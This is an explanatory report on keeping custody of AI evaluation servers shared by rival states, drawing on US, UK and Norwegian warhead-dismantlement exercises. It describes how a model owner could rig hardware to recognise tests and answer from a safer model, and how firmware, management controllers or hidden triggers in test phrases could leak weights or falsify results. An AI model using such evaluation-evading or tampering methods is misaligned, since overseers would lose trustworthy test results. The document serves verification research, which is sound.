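# Chain of Custody for AI Evaluation Hardware, from the Chip Vendor to a Jointly Guarded Site

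## What the custody chain must prove, and to whom

In the testing of AI models, chain of custody means the seals, records, escorts and checks that assure two parties that the servers in front of them are the ones they chose and that nobody has altered them since. Police forces use the term for evidence, and arms-control inspectors use it for warheads and the instruments that measure them. Chain of custody becomes a problem for AI when a state agrees to let a rival test a model that the state or one of its companies has trained.

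The model owner is the state, or its company, whose model is under test. It has to load the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) onto the servers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The evaluator is the rival state that runs the tests. It has to load its test questions, and a model owner who sees them beforehand can train the model to pass. The servers come from a vendor, which answers to the law of one state. For example, the US government decides which chips Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the chips in such servers, may sell to China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. A government with that power over a company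 can press it in other ways too, and an evaluator in Beijing would have to assume that Washington might do so. Washington would have the same suspicion about Chinese servers.

The model owner fears that the servers will leak its weights, while the evaluator fears that they will falsify the results or copy its questions. Cankaya plans for the worst case in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The draft assumes that each government colludes with all its domestic companies, that the inspected party secretly tries to break the rules, and that the inspecting party tries to steal weights, code and training data.

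### Inside the server, and the limits of attestation

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, often eight to a machine. One or two general-purpose processors run the operating system and send work to the accelerators. Memory holds the weights while the model runs, and network cards connect the server to other servers. A management controller, a small separate computer on the main board, lets technicians remotely switch the server on and off, read its sensors and reinstall its software, and it keeps running when the rest of the machine is off. Most of these parts carry firmware, low-level software that starts before the operating system and is therefore hard for the operating system to inspect.

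Vendors already sell a defence against some kinds of tampering. A trusted execution environment is a protected mode of a chip in which the hardware shuts a program's memory off from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the people who administer it. Attestation is the means by which somebody elsewhere can check that the protection is in place:

1. The maker installs a private key in the chip at manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
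2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the firmware and other software that it loads.
3. The chip signs those hashes with its private key.
4. The person checking tests the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the values expected.

If everything matches, a genuine chip started with the expected software. This is very useful to a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, because the bank trusts the chipmaker and wants protection from the cloud company.

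This reasoning fails at the first step between rival states. A valid signature shows that somebody used the key the maker installed, but not that the maker kept no copy of the key or that the chip's circuits follow the published design. The signed statement also need not reveal changes to the rest of the machine, such as a device soldered between the chip and its memory. Cankaya argues that attestation and trusted execution rest on trust in the supply chain, and that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to hold off foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rate security features built into chips as the approach that offers the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but the same table lists untrusted suppliers among that approach's severe security problems.

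Attestation still has a role in a custody chain, though a smaller one. If the parties have grounds other than attestation to think a chip was sound on the day they chose it, a later signature from the same key over the same firmware is evidence that it is the same chip, started in the same way.

### Who gets it last

Nuclear disarmament researchers faced an earlier form of this problem. When inspectors from one state (the monitoring party) measure a warhead in another state's facility (the host), both have to trust the measuring instrument. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper by Brotz from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives the field's two terms for establishing that trust. Certification is the process by which the host becomes confident that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal sensitive information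 outside the agreement. Authentication is the process by which the monitoring party becomes confident that the equipment gives correct and complete data. Brotz reduces both to showing that the equipment has the agreed functions and no others. Showing that it has no others is much harder. Running a model on a server shows that the server can run it, but will not expose a hidden function that has not yet been switched on.

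In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory presentation, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) sum up the conflict between certification by the host and authentication by the monitoring party in a question: "Who gets it last?" Once the host has certified an instrument, it wants nobody else to touch it before use, because even a minute of unsupervised access could undo the certification. The monitoring party wants the same after authenticating it, for the same reason. Traditionally, each side tried to solve this by building the instrument itself and keeping control of it until use, but they cannot both do so. The Los Alamos solution is for the host to certify several identical copies, from which the monitoring party randomly picks one to use and at least one to take home and examine.

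MacArthur and his colleagues also noted that the host requires total confidence in certification, while the monitoring party requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They considered this asymmetry only apparent, because either party can veto the design. It still has a practical basis, since inspectors can often repeat a reading they doubt, but the host cannot undo a leak. NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, similarly concluded from fifteen years of joint work with Britain that the monitoring party needs enough data to confirm the host's declarations, and that the host needs assurance that its most sensitive information stays protected throughout.

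When the thing under test is an AI model, each party needs to both certify and authenticate the same machines. The model owner is roughly in the host's position and the evaluator in the monitoring party's. But the evaluator has its own secret to protect, the test questions, so it needs certification as well as authentication. The model owner needs authentication too, because a falsified score could make a compliant model look dangerous.

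Commercial hardware also makes this worse by breaking two Los Alamos design rules, which forbid "black boxes" and secret keys from either side so that each can inspect whatever the other supplies. An AI accelerator's design is a trade secret, and its attestation works only because it holds a key that nobody can read out. The host and the monitoring party can design a radiation detector together, but two rival states are not going to design an accelerator together for one evaluation, so they have to buy one.

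Buying equipment from a third party does not make it neutral. Brotz treats equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, meaning that party could handle it unobserved by the other. If the host buys an off-the-shelf instrument and has it ready before the inspectors arrive, the inspectors must treat it as supplied by the host. Cankaya assumes that a government and its companies act as one, so under Brotz's rule a server in the vendor's warehouse already counts as supplied by the vendor's state. The chain of custody therefore starts with a machine that one party has reason to distrust, and seals and escorts can only preserve the condition it was in when they began.

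### What there is to hide

The crudest attack is to swap a whole server for a look-alike. An evaluator could use the look-alike to keep a copy of the model's weights or transmit them. A model owner could use it to recognise a test and answer from a less dangerous model than the one being evaluated, or to store the questions for later use.

Altering one part of a server takes less effort than swapping the whole machine, and it leaves the serial number on the case correct. A network card or memory module with an extra component inside could let the evaluator get model weights out of the building. The model owner could use the same kind of part to copy test questions, or to change answers on their way from the accelerators to the log.

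Altered firmware leaves no physical mark. Someone alone with a server for a short time may be able to rewrite its firmware, and the management controller is an attractive target because it can access much of the machine. The evaluator could use an altered controller to copy memory to storage that the operating system does not list, and the model owner could use one to report that the approved software had started when something else had.

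False records conceal other kinds of tampering rather than altering the server itself. A forged log entry can hide the hour when a server left its escort, and a copied serial number can make a substitute look like the original. A party that dislikes a result can also use false records. A model owner with a bad score could fabricate evidence of a broken seal to get the evaluation thrown out, and an evaluator could do the same as a pretext for accusing the other side of cheating.

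### The covert adversary

No inspection will find every one of these changes in every server, and a thorough inspection destroys the server. Whether a partial inspection is worth anything depends on what sort of cheat the parties expect. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only if discovery is unlikely enough. Write *p* for the probability of detection, *C* for the cost of getting caught and *G* for the expected gain. Cheating does not pay when

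*p* × *C* > *G*.

If an inspection has a one-in-five chance of finding an altered server, it deters cheating only when the loss from exposure is more than five times the gain from the alteration. A state that wants to stay in an agreement and keep its reputation for honouring agreements may well face a loss that large. Sampling is useful because a cheat who does not know which servers the other side will open risks discovery on every server it alters, and the inspectors need to find only one.

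The argument applies better to the evaluator's worry about falsified results than to the model owner's worry about theft. It suits the evaluator especially well when the two states expect to run many evaluations and a single discovery would spoil the rest. But the weights of a leading model might be worth so much that a rival would accept being exposed afterwards, and no penalty would undo the theft. The Los Alamos scheme reflects the same long-standing distinction between total and appropriate confidence, because the host certifies every copy and only the monitoring party relies on a sample.

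Cankaya cautions that *p* may be lower than the inspectors believe, because an attacker can rehearse on replicas and try only the attacks that have worked. He also warns that inspectors cannot tell from a failed check alone what caused it. If a cheat can pass off a discovery as a malfunction, getting caught has smaller consequences, but if members treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. He recommends testing the system beforehand for its usual false alarms and agreeing in advance on steps for disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice.

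### The stages, and who holds the servers

No published procedure covers the whole journey from the vendor to a site that both states guard. The Los Alamos steps cover the middle of it, with an agreed purchase replacing joint development. Cankaya's design relies on cross-checks between each side's own hardware instead of mutually trusted chips. It starts with a system already running and leaves secure setup out of scope, though Cankaya names the supply chain and the construction process as possible targets for an attacker. The stages, in order, are as follows.

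| Stage | Who holds the servers | When one party could be alone with them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and purchase | The vendor | Throughout, for the vendor and its state |
| Joint random selection from the lot, the set of supposedly identical servers on offer | The vendor, with both parties' inspectors present | Before the inspectors arrive |
| Destructive examination of sample units | Each party, in its own laboratory; the operating units and sealed spares stay under both parties' seals | By design in the laboratories, since those units never go into service |
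| Sealing and escorted shipment | A carrier, with escorts from both parties | Customs, cargo holds, overnight storage |
| Acceptance testing | Both parties, at the guarded site | Any test or repair that one party carries out by itself |

After acceptance, the model owner loads its weights and the evaluator loads its tests. From then on, a mistake made at any earlier stage can expose the weights or the tests. MacArthur and his colleagues described joint development as only partly tested and random selection as potentially cumbersome and expensive. They considered the draw itself a small part of the work, because every copy needs its own chain of custody.

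### Agreements and pilots by December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI testing, but nothing they have announced covers shared machines. On 26 September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). They also agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), neither arrangement has any enforcement or verification mechanism, and both are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to avoid misunderstanding.

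Officials came closest to discussing evaluation on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They can do that by sharing documents, each using its own hardware. The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The accord commits the US and its nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies, and China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings. The two states therefore disagree over the supply chain from which a jointly trusted server would have to come. When the leaders met in Shenzhen later that week,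 the AI result Bessent reported was that humans should always be involved in military decisions, with no mention of test hardware.

Research is at an earlier stage than the diplomacy might suggest. In July 2025, the work that Baker and colleagues listed as still to be done included pilot programmes and small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure. Two company projects have since started, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written after July 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that uses network taps and recomputation to check what the servers have run. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo does not describe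 either as hardware that two states hold jointly. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judged that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing. Unannounced trials may exist, but public reporting to the end of November 2026 shows no agreement or pilot that provides for jointly held evaluation hardware.

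## What warhead-dismantlement exercises found about custody between states

There is no jointly held AI hardware to learn from, so the closest evidence on custody between states comes from nuclear disarmament research. Between 2002 and 2011 Britain took part in seven exercises, four with the United States and three with Norway, that rehearsed steps in verifying that a state has dismantled a warhead. Dismantling here means separating the warhead's fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the nuclear explosion) from its high explosives. Inspectors cannot watch this, because warhead designs are secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire the weapons. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of British research for the scientists' group British Pugwash, explains that Britain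 takes the treaty to mean that inspectors must learn no design information at all. Inspectors therefore track closed containers into and out of a room, and use seals, records and radiation measurements to work out whether the material that came out is the material that went in.

### Norway plays the weapon state, 2008 and 2009

The UK–Norway Initiative began in 2007 as the first joint research on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. The partners swapped roles for the first two exercises, so the hosts had no real warhead secrets to give away. Norwegians played Torland, a fictional nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its ten remaining Odin gravity bombs, and British participants played inspectors from Luvania, a fictional state with no nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. VERTIC,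 a London organisation that works on treaty verification, was the independent observer.

In December 2008 the inspectors toured a mock weapons laboratory at a real Norwegian nuclear site and negotiated what they could do there once dismantling began. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, VERTIC's account of the exercises by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that the inspectors wanted two lines of defence at every point, so that if one failed they could use the other to investigate. They also asked to measure the bomb outside its container. The hosts suspected a ploy and refused, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape. When the hosts did agree to requests, they preferred to agree "in principle", which left them room to object later.

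Both teams thought they had settled most issues by the end of the visit, but their written agreement lacked so much detail that the planners had to fill the gaps outside the exercise. The planners sent the players the result as a set of minutes, which many of the British players never read. When the inspectors returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling, the teams still had to negotiate many details before they could start.

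The monitoring then took several days and went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors swept the dismantling area with gamma and neutron detectors, to check that nobody had hidden radioactive material there beforehand.
2. They sealed the area from the inside and from then on checked every person, tool and container that crossed its boundary, except the sealed containers that the hosts declared to hold the bomb or its core.
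3. They marked each seal with glitter in adhesive, which gave it a random pattern, and photographed it. In their own office they later compared old and new photographs on their own software.
4. After each stage they tested the container said to hold the bomb's core with a jointly designed instrument that showed only a green or a red light. They used ordinary detectors on the other containers to confirm that nothing radioactive was leaving in them.
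5. Each night the core stayed in a store that the inspectors had secured, and at the end it went into a monitored storage building.

The inspectors reported an unbroken chain of custody. The instrument had shown green all four times they used it, and they had high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two countries' joint paper for a treaty conference, describes the weaknesses more openly. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. Applying and checking the seals took a lot of time, and the inspectors could hardly seal the vehicles. The hosts had also draped covers over secret tools, which the inspectors couldn't seal because the technicians needed to use them. A cover might therefore have hidden a shielded box for smuggling material out.

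The hosts also lost control at times. The agreed plan was for Torland's staff to take every measurement while the inspectors watched. After a misunderstanding, the inspectors took the measurements themselves, and because they sometimes outnumbered the hosts, they were occasionally alone with the containers. A custody plan for servers would fail in the same way if one side had too few escorts on duty.

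During the exercise, a site employee who knew nothing about it pulled on a door and disturbed some seals. Cameras were the inspectors' second line of defence, and the footage showed that the disturbance was innocent, but the cameras were only notional. In a real inspection without footage, the inspecting state would have had to decide whether to believe the host's explanation.

### Britain plays a guarded host, 2010

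In December 2010 the partners reversed roles. Britain played Torland at its own Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an area that had no part in British dismantlement work, and Norway sent the inspectors. The exercise covered a first visit to a storage building, where the inspectors had to learn the layout, get to know the containers, try out seals and plan how to use a radiation detector. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests but not volunteer help.

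Norway and the United Kingdom reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the inspectors achieved little. The hosts gave them no building plans and described the building so ambiguously that the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. The inspectors hoped to make up for the missing plans by going inside, but they could not move freely enough to identify routes the hosts could use to divert material. The hosts also would not discuss how the container was built, so the inspectors could not tell whether a seal on it would reveal an opening, and they doubted that they could stop the hosts from fooling the detector. Fire and explosives rules shortened their time in the building and made it harder for them to communicate with one another.

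The contrast with 2009 suggests that a custody plan can depend heavily on the host's attitude, though other conditions had also changed. In 2010 the inspectors made only a first visit, and it was to a real military site with its own safety rules. The partners concluded that a helpful host is an advantage, but that only agreed and unambiguous procedures can protect either side if the other changes its behaviour. They also expected inspectors to need several visits, with much discussion before the first.

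### The British–American exercises

A 1958 agreement lets Britain and the United States share nuclear weapon secrets, so they could rehearse in working weapons plants without a security breach if a technique failed. In May 2002 an American team played a foreign delegation at Burghfield, the British warhead assembly plant. During the negotiations, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. The hosts let carefully briefed staff answer the visitors' questions, some of them searching, and according to NNSA no sensitive information got out.

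In February 2006 the Americans hosted a return visit at Pantex, their own assembly plant. The visitors had to gather what they needed to plan how to verify the removal of 200 warhead cores. Pantex staff gave scripted answers, and the visitors at first wondered whether the staff were real employees. The visitors grew more confident as they heard more, and the hosts accepted their proposed custody and authentication measures "in principle". But the two sides concluded that a host could not give that much access in a visit restricted to unclassified information.

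The third exercise, "PG", took place at Burghfield in September 2008. Over two weeks the teams practised custody of two declared warheads, one based on uranium and one on plutonium. Much of the equipment was imaginary. Nobody ran continuous video surveillance, and a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory filtered the secret measurements by hand, which a machine would do in a real inspection. When the teams got stuck, they stepped out of their roles and agreed on assumptions that let them carry on.

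The Warhead Monitored Dismantlement exercise of November 2011 was the most realistic. For 18 months beforehand, the two governments played fictional countries negotiating an agreement, while joint working groups chose the custody and measurement methods. The hosts then dismantled a detailed mock-up, with real fissile material and simulated explosives, in a working British nuclear facility. The teams surrounded the work with what they called a room within a room, a boundary of cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals, unique identifiers and radiation detectors at the doorways, to show that nobody had removed or swapped the fissile material. The two sides also ran into the conflict that MacArthur and his colleagues put as "Who gets it last?" when they tried to authenticate the inspection equipment.

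### Seals, instruments, shifts and procedures

Dismantling a warhead necessarily breaks seals. In the 2009 exercise, the bomb's core came out of the closed room in a different container at each stage, so no seal could show that it was the same core as in the stage before. The inspectors used a radiation measurement to show this, then sealed the new container. Server custody will have similar gaps whenever a customs officer opens a crate or a technician replaces a part, and the parties will need some measurement of the machine itself to show that it is still the same server.

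When British and American scientists tested unknown objects in sealed containers at Livermore in 2005, each technique confirmed some of the declared properties, but none confirmed all of them. The 2011 exercise showed that one system's estimate of the minimum mass of plutonium depended heavily on assumptions about the object. NNSA also notes that it is easier to confirm that material is present in a container than that it is absent, because shielding can hide it. Confirming that all of the material is in one place is harder still, and the usual method requires searching everywhere else. Inspectors checking a server for extra components face the harder task of confirming absence.

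Instruments need custody as much as the items they measure. In 2009 the hosts supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. After 2010, Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that both sides have to consider the security of equipment while it is deployed, operated and retrieved. The 2009 inspectors also needed a lightly restricted office outside the secure area, and the two sides found it surprisingly complicated to move things between the office and the secure area. They thought a host would probably approve handwritten notes or a photograph of a seal, but probably not computers or complex data files. An AI evaluation cannot avoid this problem, because the model's weights and the evaluator's test questions are complex data files.

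People were also a weak point. During the two weeks of PG, the monitors worked in shifts and learned how carefully each team had to brief the next. Standard tools for lining up the camera helped them match later photographs of a seal to the first. Escorts travelling with a shipment of servers will also change over, perhaps in different countries, and one incomplete handover could leave hours when nobody can vouch for the hardware.

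The teams also learned from PG to write down inspection procedures beforehand, because otherwise they had to make decisions on the spot and out of role. Britain and Norway had the same experience with the minutes that nobody read. Participants in an exercise can stop and ask the planners what should happen next, but rival states have no planners to ask, so a gap in the text becomes a dispute that either side can exploit.

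### Trust and confidence

The UK–Norway partners came to distinguish trust from confidence. King's College London, which worked with them on the question, defines trust as what a party believes about another's motives and intentions, and confidence as what it knows from evidence. A state may be confident of catching a violation by a rival it distrusts, yet unable to notice a change in the conduct of a partner it trusts. Norway and the United Kingdom argue that verification has to produce high confidence at any level of trust, and they warn that parties who get to know each other may mistake the trust between them for confidence in the process.

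Something like that may have happened in 2009. The teams grew friendlier as the work went on, and the inspectors listed the hosts' "exemplary" cooperation among the reasons for their high confidence. Cooperation is a good reason for trust, but a host who planned to cheat would also want to seem cooperative. Cliff and colleagues note that the inspectors suspected a host might give way on small issues to distract them from larger ones. Openness can still provide some evidence, because inspectors who have plenty of consistent information about a host's routine will more easily notice a departure from it.

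From 2013 the Initiative and King's College London studied these questions through exercises in Norway for students. In April 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom reported that six exercises had taken place, with students from British, American, German, Russian, Egyptian and South African universities. The students heard lectures on verification, received a mission briefing and then carried out an inspection under agreed rules. The researchers controlled the technical information that should affect confidence and the human factors that should affect trust, and looked for effects on the students' final assessment. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and feedback during play, and were still analysing it when the two governments reported.

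This design is closer to a controlled experiment than the seven exercises between governments, each of which happened once with a single pair of teams. Its participants also came from states that distrust each other, but they were students, who have far less at stake than officials.

### The initialization problem

The inspectors in 2009 could not confirm that the object they followed was an Odin bomb. Even a perfect chain of custody shows only that the object at the end is the same one as at the beginning. The instrument's green light meant that the container gave off the declared radiation, but many other objects could do the same. The hosts supplied serial numbers, dates and dimensions, but a host can forge documents. The partners called this the initialization problem and left it unsolved.

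Several inspectors complained to VERTIC that custody had started "too late", at the door of the dismantling building. Cliff and colleagues recommend starting as early as possible, ideally when the military removes the warhead from its missile. A 1997 study for the US Department of Energy reached a similar conclusion. The reasoning is that a warhead on a deployed missile is much more likely to be genuine than one that arrives in a crate.

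Inspectors need to establish whether a server was sound when the first seal went on. Starting custody earlier helps less for servers than for warheads, because server parts come from many factories and inspectors would have to follow each part from its origin. However, the parties can take servers apart, which inspectors may not do with warheads. The findings apply to the remaining servers only if those servers match the ones taken apart and the examiners can recognise an alteration.

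### What happens when the host cheats

No host tried to cheat in the UK–Norway exercises, and NNSA describes no attempt at diversion in the four British–American ones. The exercises are good evidence that two states can carry out the procedures without giving away secrets, but they don't measure how often the procedures would catch cheating.

The best public evidence comes from Field Test 34, which the United States ran in 1967 at four of its own nuclear plants, with hosts instructed to deceive the inspectors. The hosts presented 72 weapons for destruction, of which 40 were real and 32 fake. Anderson and colleagues report that inspectors with the least access judged fewer than half correctly, so they would have done better by calling every weapon real. Inspectors with the most access judged about 80 per cent correctly. The hosts also cheated in 48 of 96 tests on the plutonium recovered from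 the weapons, and the inspectors caught at most three of these attempts. They caught none of 32 attempts with uranium. Larger teams did no better than small ones.

The overall detection rate was about 4 per cent. One trick was to make the measuring equipment give a false purity reading, which misled the inspectors about how much material the plant had produced. The American testers nonetheless thought that 4 per cent was a substantial risk for a cheat. Cliff and colleagues calculate that somebody who cheats 20 times has a 56 per cent chance of being caught at least once, assuming each attempt carries the same independent risk. That figure is little reassurance to a model owner, since a thief who needs only one altered server may need only one attempt. At 4 per cent, a single attempt is unattractive only if the cheat's loss from exposure would be more than 25 times the gain it hopes for.

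Detection may have improved a great deal since 1967. British researchers told the Pugwash reviewers that they had studied ways of cheating and how to counter them, and believed they could now do much better, but they had not discussed this work in public.

Britain's partners in the seven exercises were its allies, but rivals have also cooperated on warhead measurements, with mixed results. In 1989 American scientists measured the radiation from a Soviet warhead on the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea for about 20 minutes and kept the full readings. Some people have since suggested that the object was not a warhead, which is the initialization problem again. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency held nearly 200 meetings on verifying material from weapons and built a prototype measuring system. But Cliff and colleagues judged that this work did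 not solve the question of how inspectors can know that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

### A warhead and a server compared

A server is easier to guard than a warhead until somebody loads a model onto it. It holds no state secrets, so both parties can look inside it, photograph it and keep guards beside it day and night. They can also study drawings of its crate before choosing a seal, which the Norwegian inspectors could not do on their 2010 visit, and they do not have to work around explosives. The difficulties of that visit came largely from secrecy and safety rules that do not apply to a server with no model on it.

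This advantage ends when the model owner loads the weights. From then on the server contains something as sensitive to its owner as a warhead design, and the owner will not let the evaluator open the machine or take it away. Any doubt about the hardware that remains at that point becomes very hard to settle. The evaluator would be in the position of the 2009 inspectors, with only a closed container and whatever output the other side permits.

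An AI server's complexity makes it harder to verify. An inspector can look for plutonium with a detector, because plutonium gives off characteristic radiation whether or not the host cooperates. No comparable reading separates a sound server from one with altered firmware or an extra circuit in a chip. American and British specialists who discussed the monitoring of stored warheads in 2010 called simplicity an essential design principle, because complex systems tend to cause trouble over time. The instrument that the UK and Norway designed together did one narrow task with standard electronic parts and purpose-written software. An AI server is many times more complicated, and a company designed it for other customers.

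In some ways the server is more like the measuring instrument in a warhead inspection than like the warhead, because the model is the secret object under test and the server takes the reading. The server could leak the model's weights, as a detector could record a warhead's design, or falsify answers, as a detector could be rigged to give a passing result. Custody of the instrument matters more in a server evaluation, but the exercises tested it much less thoroughly than custody of the warhead. The UK–Norway teams only pretended to authenticate their instruments, and instruments caused the sharpest conflict between the British and Americans in 2011.

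The exercises' division of roles does not suit AI evaluation either. In every exercise one state hosted and the other inspected. In 2009 the hosts supplied the equipment, searched the inspectors and read their notes before the notes left the building. The inspectors accepted this because they had no secrets of their own at risk. In an AI evaluation the evaluator brings secret questions, and it will not let the model owner read everything it carries in and out. Each state would need some of the host's powers over the other, and none of the seven exercises tried this.

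Inspection in both directions might make bargaining easier. Norway and the United Kingdom describe Torland's negotiating position in 2009 as slightly weaker, partly because only Torland was under inspection. When two states each have something to protect and something to inspect, they can trade concessions, and each knows that any restriction it demands may also apply to itself.

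## Agreeing what to buy and how to buy it

Before either state sends anyone to the vendor, the two have to agree in writing on exactly which server they are buying and which differences between units they will accept. The teams in the warhead exercises lost time over matters they had not settled in writing. If the server specification has a gap, examiners could later open two machines, find a difference and be unable to tell whether it is innocent.

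### What "identical" has to mean

Servers with the same model name can differ in many small ways. A manufacturer often buys memory modules, power supplies and fans from more than one maker and fits whatever is in stock. It may also revise a circuit board or the firmware partway through a year's production without changing the model name.

An agreement that requires "identical" servers without defining the word would reject many pairs that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a server has ten parts that each come from one of two suppliers, chosen at random with equal odds. Two untampered servers would match on all ten parts with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one pair in a thousand. Servers built in the same week would match more often, but many pairs would still differ. The parties would soon start waiving differences, and a cheat could then explain an altered part as another change of supplier.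 Norway and the United Kingdom found that technical terms vary between countries and even between facilities, and urged treaty partners to define them clearly while still drafting procedures.

The safest definition is a list. Nobody has published one for a jointly held AI server, but it might look like this:

| Part of the server | What to record | Differences to permit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machine and circuit boards | Model number and the revision of every board | None |
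| Accelerators and processors | Model, chip revision, memory size, production lot | Serial numbers and the keys inside each chip |
| Network cards, drives, memory modules | Maker, part number, firmware version | Serial numbers and network addresses |
| Power supplies, fans, cables | Maker, part number, connector type | One named alternative for each, with photographs |
| Firmware | Version and hash of every image | Listed fields that hold a unit's own numbers |
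| Settings | Which ports and remote functions are off | None |

Every entry in the last column makes cheating easier to hide, so the parties should keep the column short, even if the vendor charges more to build servers from a single set of parts.

The American researchers Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) gave a longer list in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, drawn up for a plutonium store at Mayak in Russia, where Russia was to build the measuring equipment and US inspectors were to rely on it. They wanted wiring diagrams, circuit board layouts, the code in every programmable chip, and data sheets for every component down to the resistors. They also wanted the purchase history of all components, with lot numbers and production runs. A server vendor could supply lot numbers without giving away its designs, and the numbers would help examiners tell whether an odd part appears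 in a whole batch or in one suspicious machine.

The parties can use an existing format for their security requirements. *Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification* describes how an international standard for assessing computer equipment could be used in arms control. The standard sets out requirements for a piece of equipment in a given environment and grades how thoroughly assessors have checked it. Using it would give two states a common vocabulary, but they would still have to agree on an assessor.

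### Reference hashes for firmware

Firmware allows a stricter check than most hardware does. Brotz distinguishes exact comparison, in which a single wrong bit means failure, from functional comparison, in which examiners work out what an item does and judge whether that matches the requirements. Functional comparison leaves more room for doubt, and in many cases the tools for it do not exist yet. To make an exact comparison possible, the parties could proceed as follows:

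1. The vendor gives both parties the same firmware images on the same day, for every component that carries firmware.
2. Each party computes the hash of each image on its own computer, and the two compare results.
3. They write the hashes into the specification, along with the position of any field that holds a serial number or network address.
4. At later checks, examiners read the firmware out of a server, leave out the listed fields and compute the hashes again.

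A matching hash shows that the server holds the agreed firmware, but not that the agreed firmware is sound. Geelhood and colleagues therefore also wanted the source code, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) and full build instructions, so that the monitoring party could rebuild the software and require an exact match. Server vendors generally do not release all of this material.

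Examiners will also get better evidence by reading the firmware chips directly with their own tools than by relying on a hash the server reports, because altered firmware can report the expected value. Geelhood and colleagues suggested a hash that starts from a number the inspector chooses, which prevents a machine from replaying a recorded answer. A machine with spare memory could still keep a clean copy of the agreed firmware and compute the hash from that. Their guidelines recommend removing or disabling unused memory because it could hold unexamined software, but an AI server needs a great deal of memory.

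The parties must also decide when to stop updating the firmware. Vendors release new versions to fix security holes, but every release is another chance for someone to insert malicious code. Staying on one version is the better choice for servers that will sit in a guarded room without an internet connection, because outsiders will struggle to reach the known holes. If a fault forces a change, the parties can repeat the four steps for the new version.

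### Design rules, and how an AI server measures up

*Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk 2007), a talk to a Norwegian study group, called for equipment that is "simple, modular, inspectable, verifiable". Tolk, who worked on such equipment at Sandia, was worried about a hidden switch, a feature that makes equipment give false results only when something triggers it. The Mayak guidelines, written by Pacific Northwest researchers, reflect the same worry. Geelhood and colleagues pointed out that the trigger could be as slight as the time between two button presses. In an AI server, it could be an unusual phrase in a test question.

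The main rules from the two laboratories compare with a commercial AI server as follows:

| Rule | Does a commercial AI server meet it? |
|---|---|
| No functions beyond the task | No. Remote management and many other features come as standard |
| Modular construction | Mostly. Technicians can remove cards, drives and power supplies, but several accelerators may share one board |
| Easy physical inspection | Partly. Examiners can open the case, but boards have many internal layers and chip circuits are microscopic |
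| Full documentation, including source code | No. Much of it is a trade secret |
| Unused ports and memory disabled | Partly. The parties can block ports, but cannot remove spare memory inside chips |
| Little or no operating system | No. The software that runs large models depends on one |
| Printed circuit boards, with no hand wiring | Yes |
| The same parts used throughout | Mostly. The accelerators in one server are normally all of one model |

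The parties can improve some of these answers. They can order servers without optional cards, fill unused ports with resin and install a stripped-down operating system whose source code is public. They cannot simplify the accelerator or get its full design. Geelhood and colleagues warned that if inspectors cannot establish that a measuring system is credible, it would be cheaper to believe the host's declaration. That is too pessimistic for AI servers, since inspectors can take sample units apart and an imperfect check may still deter cheating. But the warning is a good reason not to spend heavily on seals for a machine that neither side understands.

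### Joint design

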